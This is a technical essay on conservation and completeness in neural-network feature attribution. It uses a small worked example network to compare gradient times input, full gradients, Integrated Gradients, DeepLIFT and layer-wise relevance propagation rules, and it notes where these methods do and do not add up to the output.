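# Conservation and completeness in feature attribution for neural networks: when scores add up to the output, and what negative scores mean

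## What are attribution scores, and what does it mean for them to add up?

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries of a loan application, and returns a number. A feature attribution method gives each input a signed score for its part in that result. In many of these methods, the scores sum to either the model's output or the difference between that output and the output for some reference input. Researchers call this property conservation or completeness, among other names, but they use the names loosely, so the same name can refer to different equations in different papers.

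### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is made of neurons arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a simple function. In most of the examples below, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

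If the network sorts its inputs into classes, the last layer returns one raw score per class, called the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. For example, in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) traced the topic of newsgroup posts back to single words, starting from the logit of the chosen topic. Whether a method explains the logit or the probability affects what its scores should add up to. If two classes have logits of 3 and 0, the first class has a probability of about 0.95, so scores that add up to its logit do not add up to its probability.

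The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

f = 2·h1 − h2

At the input x = (2, 1), the first hidden neuron has the value ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 and the second has the value ReLU(2 + 1) = 3. The output is therefore 2·3 − 3 = 3. An attribution method has to divide this 3 between x1 and x2.

The gradient is an obvious place to start. It lists the output's derivative with respect to each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1), raising x1 by 0.1 raises h1 by 0.2, h2 by 0.1 and the output by 0.3, so the rate is 3. Raising x2 by 0.1 instead lowers h1 by 0.1, raises h2 by 0.1 and lowers the output by 0.3, so the rate is −3. The gradient at this point is therefore (3, −3).

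### From rates to contributions

A feature's contribution to the output can differ from the output's rate of change with respect to that feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would add more capital in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore contributes more, even though the second has the larger gradient.

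An attribution score, in the sense used from here on, is a number of the second sort: what a feature contributed to one particular output. (Some papers write "relevance" or "contribution" for the same thing. Below, "relevance" means only the quantity that one method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes backwards through a network.)

The dollar contributions sum to the capital, but the rates sum to 11.05, which is not an amount of anything the person owns. Similarly, the two entries of the example network's gradient sum to zero, while its output is 3. Sensitivity analysis, which Arras and colleagues used for comparison, scores each input by its squared derivative. Those scores sum to 9 + 9 = 18, which doesn't match the output either. Arras and colleagues point out that such scores divide up the steepness of the function, not its value.

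The scores (6, −3) sum to 3, the network's exact output. Each score is one of the inputs, 2 and 1, multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to that input. Later sections explain where these scores come from, why the multiplication works for this network, and which other methods give the same scores.

A contribution is always measured against something. In the investment model, the comparison is with investing nothing. For a neural network, the user picks a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate the baseline by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they have in mind how things would have gone without it. Their baseline for object recognition is an all-black image. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through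 Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they chose all zeros, since zero is the background of those images. For DNA sequences they used the expected frequencies of the four letters, or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

### Where the idea comes from

The requirement that scores add up appeared in game theory before it was applied to neural networks. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with many players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). The players earn a joint payoff, and each gets a share that depends on what the player adds to the various possible coalitions. The shares sum exactly to the payoff, a property game theorists call efficiency. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026),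 Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the idea to single predictions of a classifier, with the features as the players and the change from an expected output to the actual one as the payoff.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a version for neural networks in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They start with the output f(x) and redistribute it backward as relevance, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron receives relevance from the neurons above it and distributes the same amount among the neurons below, so the total is the same at every layer. They likened the equation for this to a conservation law. They defined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as any redistribution that satisfies a set of constraints, and many do.

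Three papers from 2017 then set the vocabulary. Shrikumar and colleagues presented DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues presented Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, and listed completeness among its axioms (an axiom here is a property demanded of an attribution method for every model and input in a stated class). They turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of left them unable to tell whether a strange result came from a bad attribution method, a misbehaving model or the unnatural inputs the test had created. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing methods, including DeepLIFT and LRP, share a common form, and connected that form to Shapley's result.

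### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

Behind the various names stand three different requirements. Write R1, …, Rn for the scores of the n inputs.

1. The scores sum to the output: R1 + … + Rn = f(x).
2. The scores sum to the output minus the baseline output: R1 + … + Rn = f(x) − f(baseline).
3. Every layer keeps the total: the relevance of the neurons in each layer, from the output down to the inputs, sums to f(x).

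In the example network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, all three hold together. The network has no biases, so its output at (0, 0) is 0, and both sums over the inputs have the same target, 3. The hidden layer keeps the total as well if each hidden neuron gets its own term in the output: 2·3 = 6 for h1 and −3 for h2. (That the hidden neurons end up with the same pair of numbers as the inputs is an accident of this example.)

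A small change to the example can make scores meet one requirement but fail another. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead, h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and the output is −1 there, so scores measured against this baseline have to sum to 3 − (−1) = 4. The pair (6, −3) still sums to the output, 3, but no longer to the difference.

If the baseline stays at (0, 0) but the output neuron gains a bias of 1, the output at x becomes 4 and the output at the baseline becomes 1, so the difference is still 3. The scores (6, −3) sum to that difference but fall 1 short of the output, because the bias belongs to no input. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, state conservation with an "approximately equal" sign for this reason. Bach and colleagues, in an example with a linear classifier, gave every input an equal share of the bias. Here that would produce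 (6.5, −2.5), which sums to 4 but credits the inputs with a constant that doesn't depend on their values.

If a method keeps the same total score at every layer, its input scores sum to f(x), because the inputs are a layer. But a method's input scores can add up even if the method doesn't keep a total at every layer. Integrated Gradients, for example, requires only the gradient of the whole function and gives the hidden neurons no scores, so it has no layer totals to check.

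The names in use line up with the requirements as follows.

| Name | Source | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | game theory, after Shapley | the players' shares sum to the joint payoff, where a coalition of nobody earns zero |
| Conservation | Bach and colleagues | the relevance in every layer sums to f(x) |
| Summation-to-delta | Shrikumar and colleagues | the scores sum to f(x) − f(reference input) |
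| Completeness | Sundararajan and colleagues | the scores sum to f(x) − f(baseline) |
| Local accuracy | Lundberg and Lee | the scores plus an offset sum to f(x) |

Local accuracy requires the scores plus an offset to equal the output, so the scores alone sum to the output minus the offset. For DeepLIFT, Lundberg and Lee set the offset to the output at the reference input, which gives summation-to-delta. In SHAP, their own method, the offset is the expected prediction when no features are known. Efficiency also makes the scores sum to a difference if the payoff of a set of features is defined as the model's output with those features present minus its output with none.

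Even careful authors sometimes confuse scores that add up to the output with scores that add up to its difference from a baseline output. Sarpong and Commey write that LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all satisfy completeness in the form of a difference from a baseline, but the layer-wise conservation in their own list of axioms makes the scores add up to f(x), with no baseline subtracted. The two totals agree only if the baseline output is zero. This is often nearly true in practice, because Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, and they report that the black image has this property for image models. With such a baseline, reading the scores as a division of the output itself is often harmless. When the baseline output is large, that reading is misleading because the scores add up to something far from the output.

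From here on, "completeness" refers to either sum over the inputs, with the target stated each time, and "conservation" means that the total is the same at every layer.

### What the total settles and what it leaves open

Completeness is attractive mainly because it gives scores a unit. In the investment model, the scores are in dollars. In the example network, a score of 6 means 6 points of logit, and one can compare it with the output of 3 or with another feature's score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when the output is used as a quantity and not just to pick the top label. Their example is a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit features. A customer whose premium is $200 above the baseline could see how many of those dollars are attributed to each entry in the credit record. They also describe completeness as a sanity check that the accounting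 is reasonably comprehensive. Samek and colleagues write that one can read the summed scores of a conservative explanation as the total evidence at the output.

Scores that add up to the output cannot always be read as percentages of it. With scores of (6, −3), the output is 3, so x1 would account for 200 per cent of it and x2 for minus 100 per cent. The meaning of negative scores, and their effect on the size of the other scores, need separate treatment.

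The more basic limitation is that completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. If a model has one input, its score must equal that sum. If it has two inputs and the scores must add up to 3, then (6, −3), (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (103, −100) all satisfy completeness. For a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels with one score per pixel, 9,999 of the 10,000 scores can be chosen freely.

Bach and colleagues acknowledged that a division that keeps the total at every layer is neither unique nor guaranteed to be meaningful, and they constructed a bad one as an example. It divides the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. With terms of 6 and −3, x1 gets two thirds of the output and x2 gets one third, so the scores are (2, 1), which sum to 3. But the score of x2 is positive, although raising x2 lowers the output. This method always gives every input the same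 sign as the prediction, which Bach and colleagues called unrealistic for many classification problems. They suggested that one could add constraints, for example that an input with a larger weighted activation should not get a smaller share of a neuron's relevance, but noted that even this does not determine the exact values.

Even reasonable methods can divide the same total differently. The function min(x1, x2) returns the smaller of its two inputs. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores must sum to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that giving everything to the smaller input can hide the fact that both inputs matter,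 and they designed an additional rule for DeepLIFT partly to avoid this.

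## When does gradient times input add up to the output?

The scores (6, −3) in the example network come from gradient times input, which multiplies each input by its entry in the gradient. This method does not guarantee completeness, because a derivative only describes how the function behaves close to one point. For f(x) = x², the derivative at x = 3 is 6, so the score is 18, twice the output of 9. Whether the scores add up to the output depends on how the output changes when all the inputs are scaled by the same factor.

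### Euler's theorem

A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c to the power k:

f(c·x) = c^k · f(x)

Linear functions have degree 1 and constants have degree 0, as Border (2000), in *Euler’s Theorem for Homogeneous Functions*, notes. The functions x² and x1·x2 have degree 2. Euler's theorem says that for any differentiable function of this kind, the products of input and derivative sum to k times the output:

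x1·∂f/∂x1 + … + xn·∂f/∂xn = k·f(x)

We can prove the theorem by holding x fixed and differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to c. The left side becomes, by the chain rule, the sum over i of xi times ∂f/∂xi, with the derivatives evaluated at c·x. The right side becomes k·c^(k−1)·f(x). Setting c = 1 gives the theorem.

The products on the left are the gradient times input scores, so they sum to the output if the degree is 1 and to twice the output if it is 2, as with x².

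A ReLU network without biases has degree 1. Multiplying a number by a positive factor c doesn't change its sign, so ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Weighted sums without a bias scale the same way, so multiplying the network's input by c multiplies its output by c. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses this to prove that gradient times input sums to f(x) in every such network.

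In the example, doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles both hidden neurons from 3 to 6 and the output from 3 to 6. Both neurons are active at (2, 1), so near that point the network computes

f = 2·(2·x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) = 3·x1 − 3·x2

The gradient is therefore (3, −3), as before, and the scores (6, −3) sum to the output of 3, as the theorem requires.

The ReLU has no derivative when a neuron's weighted sum is exactly 0, so software uses a slope set by convention. This happens in h1 at (1, 2), where the weighted sum is 2 − 2 = 0. A slope of 0 gives scores of (−1, −2), and a slope of 1 gives (3, −6). These are very different explanations, but both sum to the output of −3 because the terms inside h1 cancel whichever slope is used.

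### The network does not have to be linear

Gradient times input can satisfy completeness even when the function is not linear, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey, which says it does so "only when f is linear". The example network is a counterexample. A linear function that returns 3 at (2, 1) must return −3 at (−2, −1), but the network returns 0 there because both neurons are off. Its scores still add up to the output, both at (2, 1) and at other points. At (0, 1), for example, only h2 is active, so the network computes −x1 − x2, and the scores (0, −1) sum to the output of −1.

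In their survey, Sarpong and Commey also list LRP as complete and report that one version of it reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. If both statements hold, it again follows that gradient times input is complete in those networks.

By Euler's theorem and its converse, gradient times input adds up to the output at every input exactly when the function is homogeneous of degree 1, meaning that f(c·x) = c·f(x) for every positive c. If the function is differentiable at the origin, it satisfies this condition only if it is linear. (The condition gives f(x) = f(c·x)/c, and as c shrinks towards zero, the right side approaches the derivative at the origin in the direction of x, which is linear in x.) So the claim that only linear functions qualify is correct for a network of smooth neurons, such as tanh neurons. A ReLU network can satisfy the condition without being linear,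 because its linear pieces can meet in a kink at the origin. Sarpong and Commey do not restrict f to functions that are differentiable there.

### What the biases contribute

Suppose h1 gets a bias of −1, so that h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 1). At (2, 1), h1 falls from 3 to 2 and the output falls from 3 to 1. The gradient is still (3, −3), because h1 is still active and adding a constant doesn't change its slope. The scores therefore remain (6, −3), and their sum is 3, which is 2 more than the output.

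The missing −2 comes from the bias. Raising the bias by a small amount raises h1 by the same amount, and h1 enters the output with a weight of 2, so the output's derivative with respect to the bias is 2. Multiplying this by the bias gives 2·(−1) = −2, and adding that to the input scores gives the output, 6 − 3 − 2 = 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this works in every ReLU network. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input whose value is always 1. The enlarged network has no biases left, so Euler's theorem applies to it:

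f(x) = (sum of xi·∂f/∂xi over all inputs) + (sum of bj·∂f/∂bj over all biases)

They use the name full gradients for the input gradient together with the bias terms bj·∂f/∂bj.

Subtracting the output at a zero baseline does not make the scores add up to the difference. The subtraction cancels a bias in the output neuron, but it may not cancel one in a hidden neuron. At (0, 0), h1 is ReLU(−1) = 0 and the output is 0, so the difference between the outputs at (2, 1) and (0, 0) is 1, while the scores sum to 3. The hidden bias contributes −2 to the output at (2, 1) but nothing at (0, 0), where its neuron is off.

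Sometimes the biases account for the whole output. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the derivative is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Researchers call this saturation. Full gradients, the method Srinivas and Fleuret propose, assign the whole output to the outer constant. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT handle saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, but Srinivas and Fleuret object that the scores then depend on which baseline the user picks. Full gradients need no baseline, but in this example they don't tell the user which input mattered.

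In trained networks, the running averages stored in batch normalisation layers also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these averages are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters. For smooth activation functions, they replace each neuron's curve with its tangent at the current value and count the tangent's intercept as an implicit bias. For example, a sigmoid neuron with a weighted sum of 0 returns 0.5, but its slope times 0 is 0, so the implicit bias is 0.5. With this convention, gradient times input plus the bias contributions adds up to the output for any network, though partly by definition, because whatever the gradient term leaves out counts as a bias.

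For images, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the full gradients into a heatmap called FullGrad. A convolutional filter applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a map that one can lay over the image. FullGrad takes the absolute values in each map, rescales them to between 0 and 1, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and adds them up. The resulting heatmap no longer sums to the output, and Srinivas and Fleuret describe it as approximate. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad as complete, which is true of the underlying input and bias terms but not of the heatmap.

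Taking absolute values also discards the signs. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs did much better in a test of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. It did worse on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 photographs, where the tests required only identifying the pixels that matter most or least.

### Why one score per input is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no method with one score per input can satisfy both of the properties they call weak dependence and completeness. They therefore score the biases as well as the inputs.

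Weak dependence concerns piecewise-linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. Such a function divides the input space into regions and computes f(x) = w·x + b in each, where each region has its own weights w and constant b. A method satisfies weak dependence if its scores for an input depend only on the w and b of the input's region, not on where the input lies within it. The gradient satisfies weak dependence because it equals w.

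Their definition of completeness is broader than the one used here. It asks for some fixed function φ that recovers the output from the scores S(x) and the input:

φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every model f and every input x

The function φ can add up the scores, or it can multiply each score by its input and then add. With the second choice, the plain gradient passes this test in bias-free ReLU networks, even though its entries in the example sum to 0.

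If φ has to be the plain sum, the two properties conflict because constant scores have a constant sum, while the output changes within any region where the weights are not all zero. For other choices of φ, we can prove the conflict by counting parameters. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and a constant, and weak dependence means that the method turns these D + 1 numbers into D scores. Two different models must then share the same scores. For any input in the region, φ receives the same scores and the same input for both models, so it has to return the same output. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region have the same weights and the same constant, which contradicts the assumption that the models are different.

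The gradient has this problem in the example network. Near (2, 1), the original network computes 3·x1 − 3·x2 and the version with the bias computes 3·x1 − 3·x2 − 2. Both have the gradient (3, −3), but their outputs at (2, 1) are 3 and 1, so no φ can return both. Adding the constant to the scores doesn't help. For a single-input model wx + b, the score w + b is 3 for both x + 2 and 2x + 1, but their outputs at x = 2 are 4 and 5.

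(The counting step has a small gap. A discontinuous rule could pack D + 1 numbers into D by interleaving their digits, so the proof needs the scores to vary continuously with the parameters. That is a mild assumption.)

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the argument to completeness relative to a baseline. They allow for exceptions, which they call corner cases, including piecewise-linear models without bias terms and inputs that lie in the same linear region as the baseline.

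How much the conflict matters depends on what the scores are for. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with Integrated Gradients and a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The scores below use a zero baseline.

| Input | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

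All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, so Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that x2 ever scores higher.

Part of this is harmless, because scores that measure contributions should change within a region, just as doubling an investment doubles what it earns while the rate of return stays the same. Weak dependence is therefore a much more natural requirement for rates than for contributions. The change in ranking is more of a problem. It arises because Integrated Gradients also averages over the part of the path below 1, where x2 has the larger weight. That part is two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4). It should be included when explaining how the output got from its baseline value to its present one, but not when explaining what the model responds to now.

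### When other methods give the same scores

LRP with the epsilon rule is one of several methods that reduce to gradient times input under certain conditions. The rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their weighted terms. It adds a small number, the stabiliser, to the denominator to keep the result from becoming very large when the terms nearly cancel. Ancona and colleagues prove that the scores equal gradient times input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, and they credit earlier proofs from 2016 to Shrikumar and colleagues and to Kindermans and colleagues. Their proof assumes that every layer uses this rule, that the stabiliser is small enough to ignore, and that each bias receives its own share of the relevance.

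As relevance passes back through a neuron, the LRP rule multiplies it by the neuron's output divided by its weighted sum. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative, the same as the derivative. The backward pass of LRP therefore multiplies the same weights and slopes as the backward pass that computes the gradient.

We can check this on the network with the bias of −1, whose output of 1 is the sum of 4 from h1 and −3 from h2. These two contributions become the neurons' relevances.

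| Relevance passed back | x1 | x2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| From h1, with terms 4, −1 and −1 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| From h2, with terms 2 and 1 | −2 | −1 | none |
| Total | 6 | −3 | −2 |

The rule gives the inputs the same scores as gradient times input, and it gives the bias −2, as the full gradients do. Sarpong and Commey say this equivalence holds only for networks without biases, but here it holds even with a bias. It fails if the rule leaves out the biases and divides all of a neuron's relevance among its inputs.

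It also fails for some other activation functions. A sigmoid returns 0.5 when its weighted sum is 0, so the ratio of output to sum grows without limit as the sum approaches 0. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, LRP with the epsilon rule did not produce meaningful scores for sigmoid networks.

Integrated Gradients agrees with gradient times input only under a stricter condition, because biases break the agreement. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that for a function of degree k ≥ 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by k. The function's derivatives have degree k − 1, so at a fraction α of the way from zero to x, the gradient is α^(k−1) times the gradient at x. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along this path, and the average of α^(k−1) between 0 and 1 is 1/k. For x1·x2, which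 has degree 2, gradient times input at (2, 1) gives (2, 2), which sums to twice the output of 2. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1), which sums to the output.

When a network is homogeneous of degree 1, its gradient is the same at every point between the origin and the input. In the original example, the gradient is (3, −3) all along the line to (2, 1), so Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along that line, also gives (6, −3). With the bias of −1, h1 is off for the first third of the line, where the gradient is (−1, −1). The average gradient is then (5/3, −7/3), and the scores are (10/3, −7/3), which sum to the output, 1.

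Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero baseline also matches the epsilon rule in networks that have no biases and whose activation functions return 0 at 0. In a bias-free ReLU network, therefore, gradient times input, LRP with the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all give the same scores. Agreement among them on such a network confirms only that the software works.

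### What happens when networks lose their biases

Hesse and colleagues suggest building networks without biases, so that a single gradient computation gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients. This works for networks made of convolutions, fully connected layers, average or max pooling, skip connections and activations with two linear pieces that meet at zero, such as ReLU. To test the effect of removing biases, they trained three image classifiers with and without them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their ResNet-50 was a variant designed to work without normalisation layers.

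| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap to Integrated Gradients with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Removing the biases lowered it by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The gap is the average relative difference between the scores from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. With biases, the two methods' scores differed almost completely, so biases matter in practice for networks of this size. The small gaps without biases come from the numerical approximation of Integrated Gradients.

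They tested the quality of the scores on AlexNet only, by blurring pixels in order of their scores and recording how the network's output or accuracy changed. In one test, the logit of the correct class should stay high as the least important pixels are blurred. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave the same result, as the theorem predicts. Both reached 7.38, compared with 3.87 for the plain gradient and 3.81 for random scores.

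The comparison leaves out gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, so it doesn't show how much removing the biases improves the scores. Integrated Gradients did somewhat better on the ordinary AlexNet than on the bias-free one in all four tests, although results from two different networks are hard to compare.

The clearest benefit is speed. Integrated Gradients needed about 128 gradient computations per image to converge, while gradient times input needs one. This matters most when the scores are part of training, for example in a penalty that discourages the network from relying on certain features. Using a ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues compared gradient times input on the bias-free network with 32-sample Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over baselines from the data. With gradient times input, a training step took 0.0086 seconds instead of 1.12,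 which is about 130 times faster, and used 4.21 gigabytes of memory instead of 14.57.

They chose 32 samples because Expected Gradients needed about that many to match their method in a separate experiment on predicting ten-year survival from medical survey data. With more samples, Expected Gradients did slightly better than their method.

In a homogeneous network, lowering an image's contrast by multiplying all its values by the same factor shrinks every logit in proportion, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. The bias-free AlexNet's accuracy therefore did not change as the contrast fell, while the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply.

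A bias-free network always returns 0 for an all-zero input, whatever the right answer would be. Its scores also compare each input with a baseline of zero, so an input close to zero tends to get a score close to zero, even if its low value is what matters. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise practitioners to check first whether their model can do without biases.

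## Which relevance-propagation rules preserve the total, and where is relevance lost?

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, starting with f(x) at the output. Bach and colleagues required each division to preserve the total but did not specify how to make it. Versions of LRP use different rules for the division, and several do not preserve the total.

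### The condition for keeping the total

Write z_ik for the term that neuron i adds to the weighted sum of neuron k in the layer above, which is the value of i times the weight between them. The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives i a share of k's relevance in proportion to this term:

s_ik = z_ik / (sum of all terms in k)

At the output neuron of the example network, the terms are 6 and −3 and sum to 3, so the shares are 2 and −1. Shares can be negative or larger than 1, but in a neuron without a bias they always sum to 1 under this rule. That is enough to preserve the total. Neuron i receives s_ik·R_k from each neuron k above it, so the relevance of a whole layer is

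sum over i of R_i = sum over k of R_k·(sum over i of s_ik)

If the bracket equals 1 for every k, the right side is the total relevance of the layer above. Applying this at each layer from the output down gives a total of f(x) at the inputs.

The equation also shows that a neuron whose shares sum to c instead of 1 changes the total by (c − 1) times its relevance. The errors of different neurons can cancel.

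LRP-0 needs no derivatives. Bach and colleagues point out that a neuron's activation function affects the result only through the neuron's output, so the rule also works for activation functions with jumps.

### Five rules on the example network

The other common rules change the shares. In the table, z+ and z− are a neuron's positive and negative terms.

| Rule | Share of a term z | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Scores of x1 and x2 | Sum |
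|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z / sum of z | 6, −3 | 6, −3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | z / (sum of z ± ε) | 4.5, −2.25 | 3.375, −1.6875 | 1.69 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | as LRP-0, with positive weights multiplied by 1 + γ | 4, −1 | 3.90, −0.90 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | α·z+ / sum of z+, or −β·z− / sum of z− | 6, −3 | 8, −8 | 0 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | z+ / sum of z+ | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

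The LRP-0 scores necessarily equal gradient times input in this network. The epsilon rule adds the stabiliser ε to the denominator. All three neurons in the example have a weighted sum of 3, so with ε = 1 each passes on 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 of its relevance. The total falls from 3 at the output to 2.25 in the hidden layer and 1.69 at the inputs.

The gamma rule favours positive evidence. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, write it as LRP-0 with each weight w replaced by w + γ·max(0, w). With γ = 1, the terms at the output become 12 and −3, so h1 gets 12/9 of the relevance and h2 gets −3/9. The terms in h1 become 8 and −1, so x1 gets 32/7 from h1 and x2 gets −4/7. The terms in h2 become 4 and 2, so x1 gets −2/3 from h2 and x2 gets −1/3.

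The gamma rule's shares sum to 1, but its denominator can be zero when the output is negative. At x = (5, 7), the network has h1 = 3, h2 = 12 and an output of 6 − 12 = −6. Doubling the positive weight changes the terms to 12 and −12, which sum to zero, so the rule divides by zero. LRP-0 is still defined at this point because its denominator is −6.

The positive-only rule is the alpha-beta rule without its negative part, so it never produces a negative score from a positive output. At (2, 1) it assigns the whole output to x1, even though x2 lowers that output.

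Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below it.

### Neurons without negative terms

The alpha-beta rule distributes α times a neuron's relevance among its positive terms and −β times its relevance among its negative terms. Since α − β = 1, this seems to preserve the total. Bach and colleagues write the second factor as β and require α + β = 1, so "alpha 2, beta 1" is α = 2 and β = −1 in their notation. They introduced the rule to stabilise the division in a way that "does not leak relevance". Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also list it among the rules that guarantee conservation.

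The guarantee assumes that each neuron has both positive and negative terms. In the example, h2 has a relevance of −3, but its terms, 2 and 1, are both positive. These terms receive twice the relevance, −6, and there are no negative terms to receive the offsetting +3. Neuron h2 therefore sends −4 to x1 and −2 to x2, while h1 sends them 12 and −6. The resulting scores are (8, −8), which sum to 0, although the output is 3.

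Using a factor of 1 at any neuron whose terms all have the same sign fixes this. Then h2 sends −2 and −1, and the scores are (10, −7), which sum to 3. Bach and colleagues handle a similar case in image classifiers that count visual patterns. A pattern's count can be zero and still affect the prediction, so its relevance can't be divided in proportion to each local image feature's contribution to the count. They split the relevance equally among those features to preserve the total.

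The error can also reverse a sign. At x = (0, 1), only h2 is active and the output is −1. The output neuron's only term is negative, so h2 receives −1 times the output, which is +1. h2 doubles this and gives x2 a score of 2, whereas LRP-0 gives x2 a score of −1. Under the positive-only rule, all the relevance disappears because the output neuron has no positive term, so x1 and x2 both score 0.

Hidden neurons with hundreds of inputs usually have terms of both signs, but average pooling gives every input the same positive weight. If those inputs come from a ReLU, no term is negative, and applying alpha 2, beta 1 doubles the total. Implementations therefore need a separate rule for pooling. Running the example network at (2, 1) shows how a program treats neurons without negative terms. The program returns (8, −8) if it applies the formula as written and (10, −7) if it corrects the factor.

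Bach and colleagues also mention α = β = 1/2 in their notation. This choice gives the negative terms a positive share, so every score has the same sign as the output. Earlier in the paper, they criticised another rule for this property.

### Stabilisers and biases

The stabiliser has to push the denominator away from zero, so Bach and colleagues add ε when the weighted sum is positive and subtract it when the sum is negative. Nyiri and Gibaru print the rule with only a plus sign. That version divides by zero when ε = 1 and the input is (0, 1), because the sum at the output neuron is −1 for that input.

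In a neuron with no bias and a positive sum S, the stabiliser absorbs a fraction ε / (S + ε) of the relevance. With ε = 1, a neuron with a sum of 100 loses about 1% and a neuron with a sum of 0.1 loses 91%. In most networks the rule therefore changes the ranking of the inputs as well as the total, because it shrinks relevance most on paths through neurons with small sums. The ranking does not change in the example because its three sums are equal, so each epsilon score is 9/16 of the corresponding LRP-0 score.

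Biases can absorb relevance or add it. If the denominator includes the bias b, a neuron whose weighted sum, including the bias, is S passes on (1 − b/S) times its relevance. In the version of the example where h1 has a bias of −1, this factor is 1.5 at h1, so the input scores sum to 3 although the output is 1.

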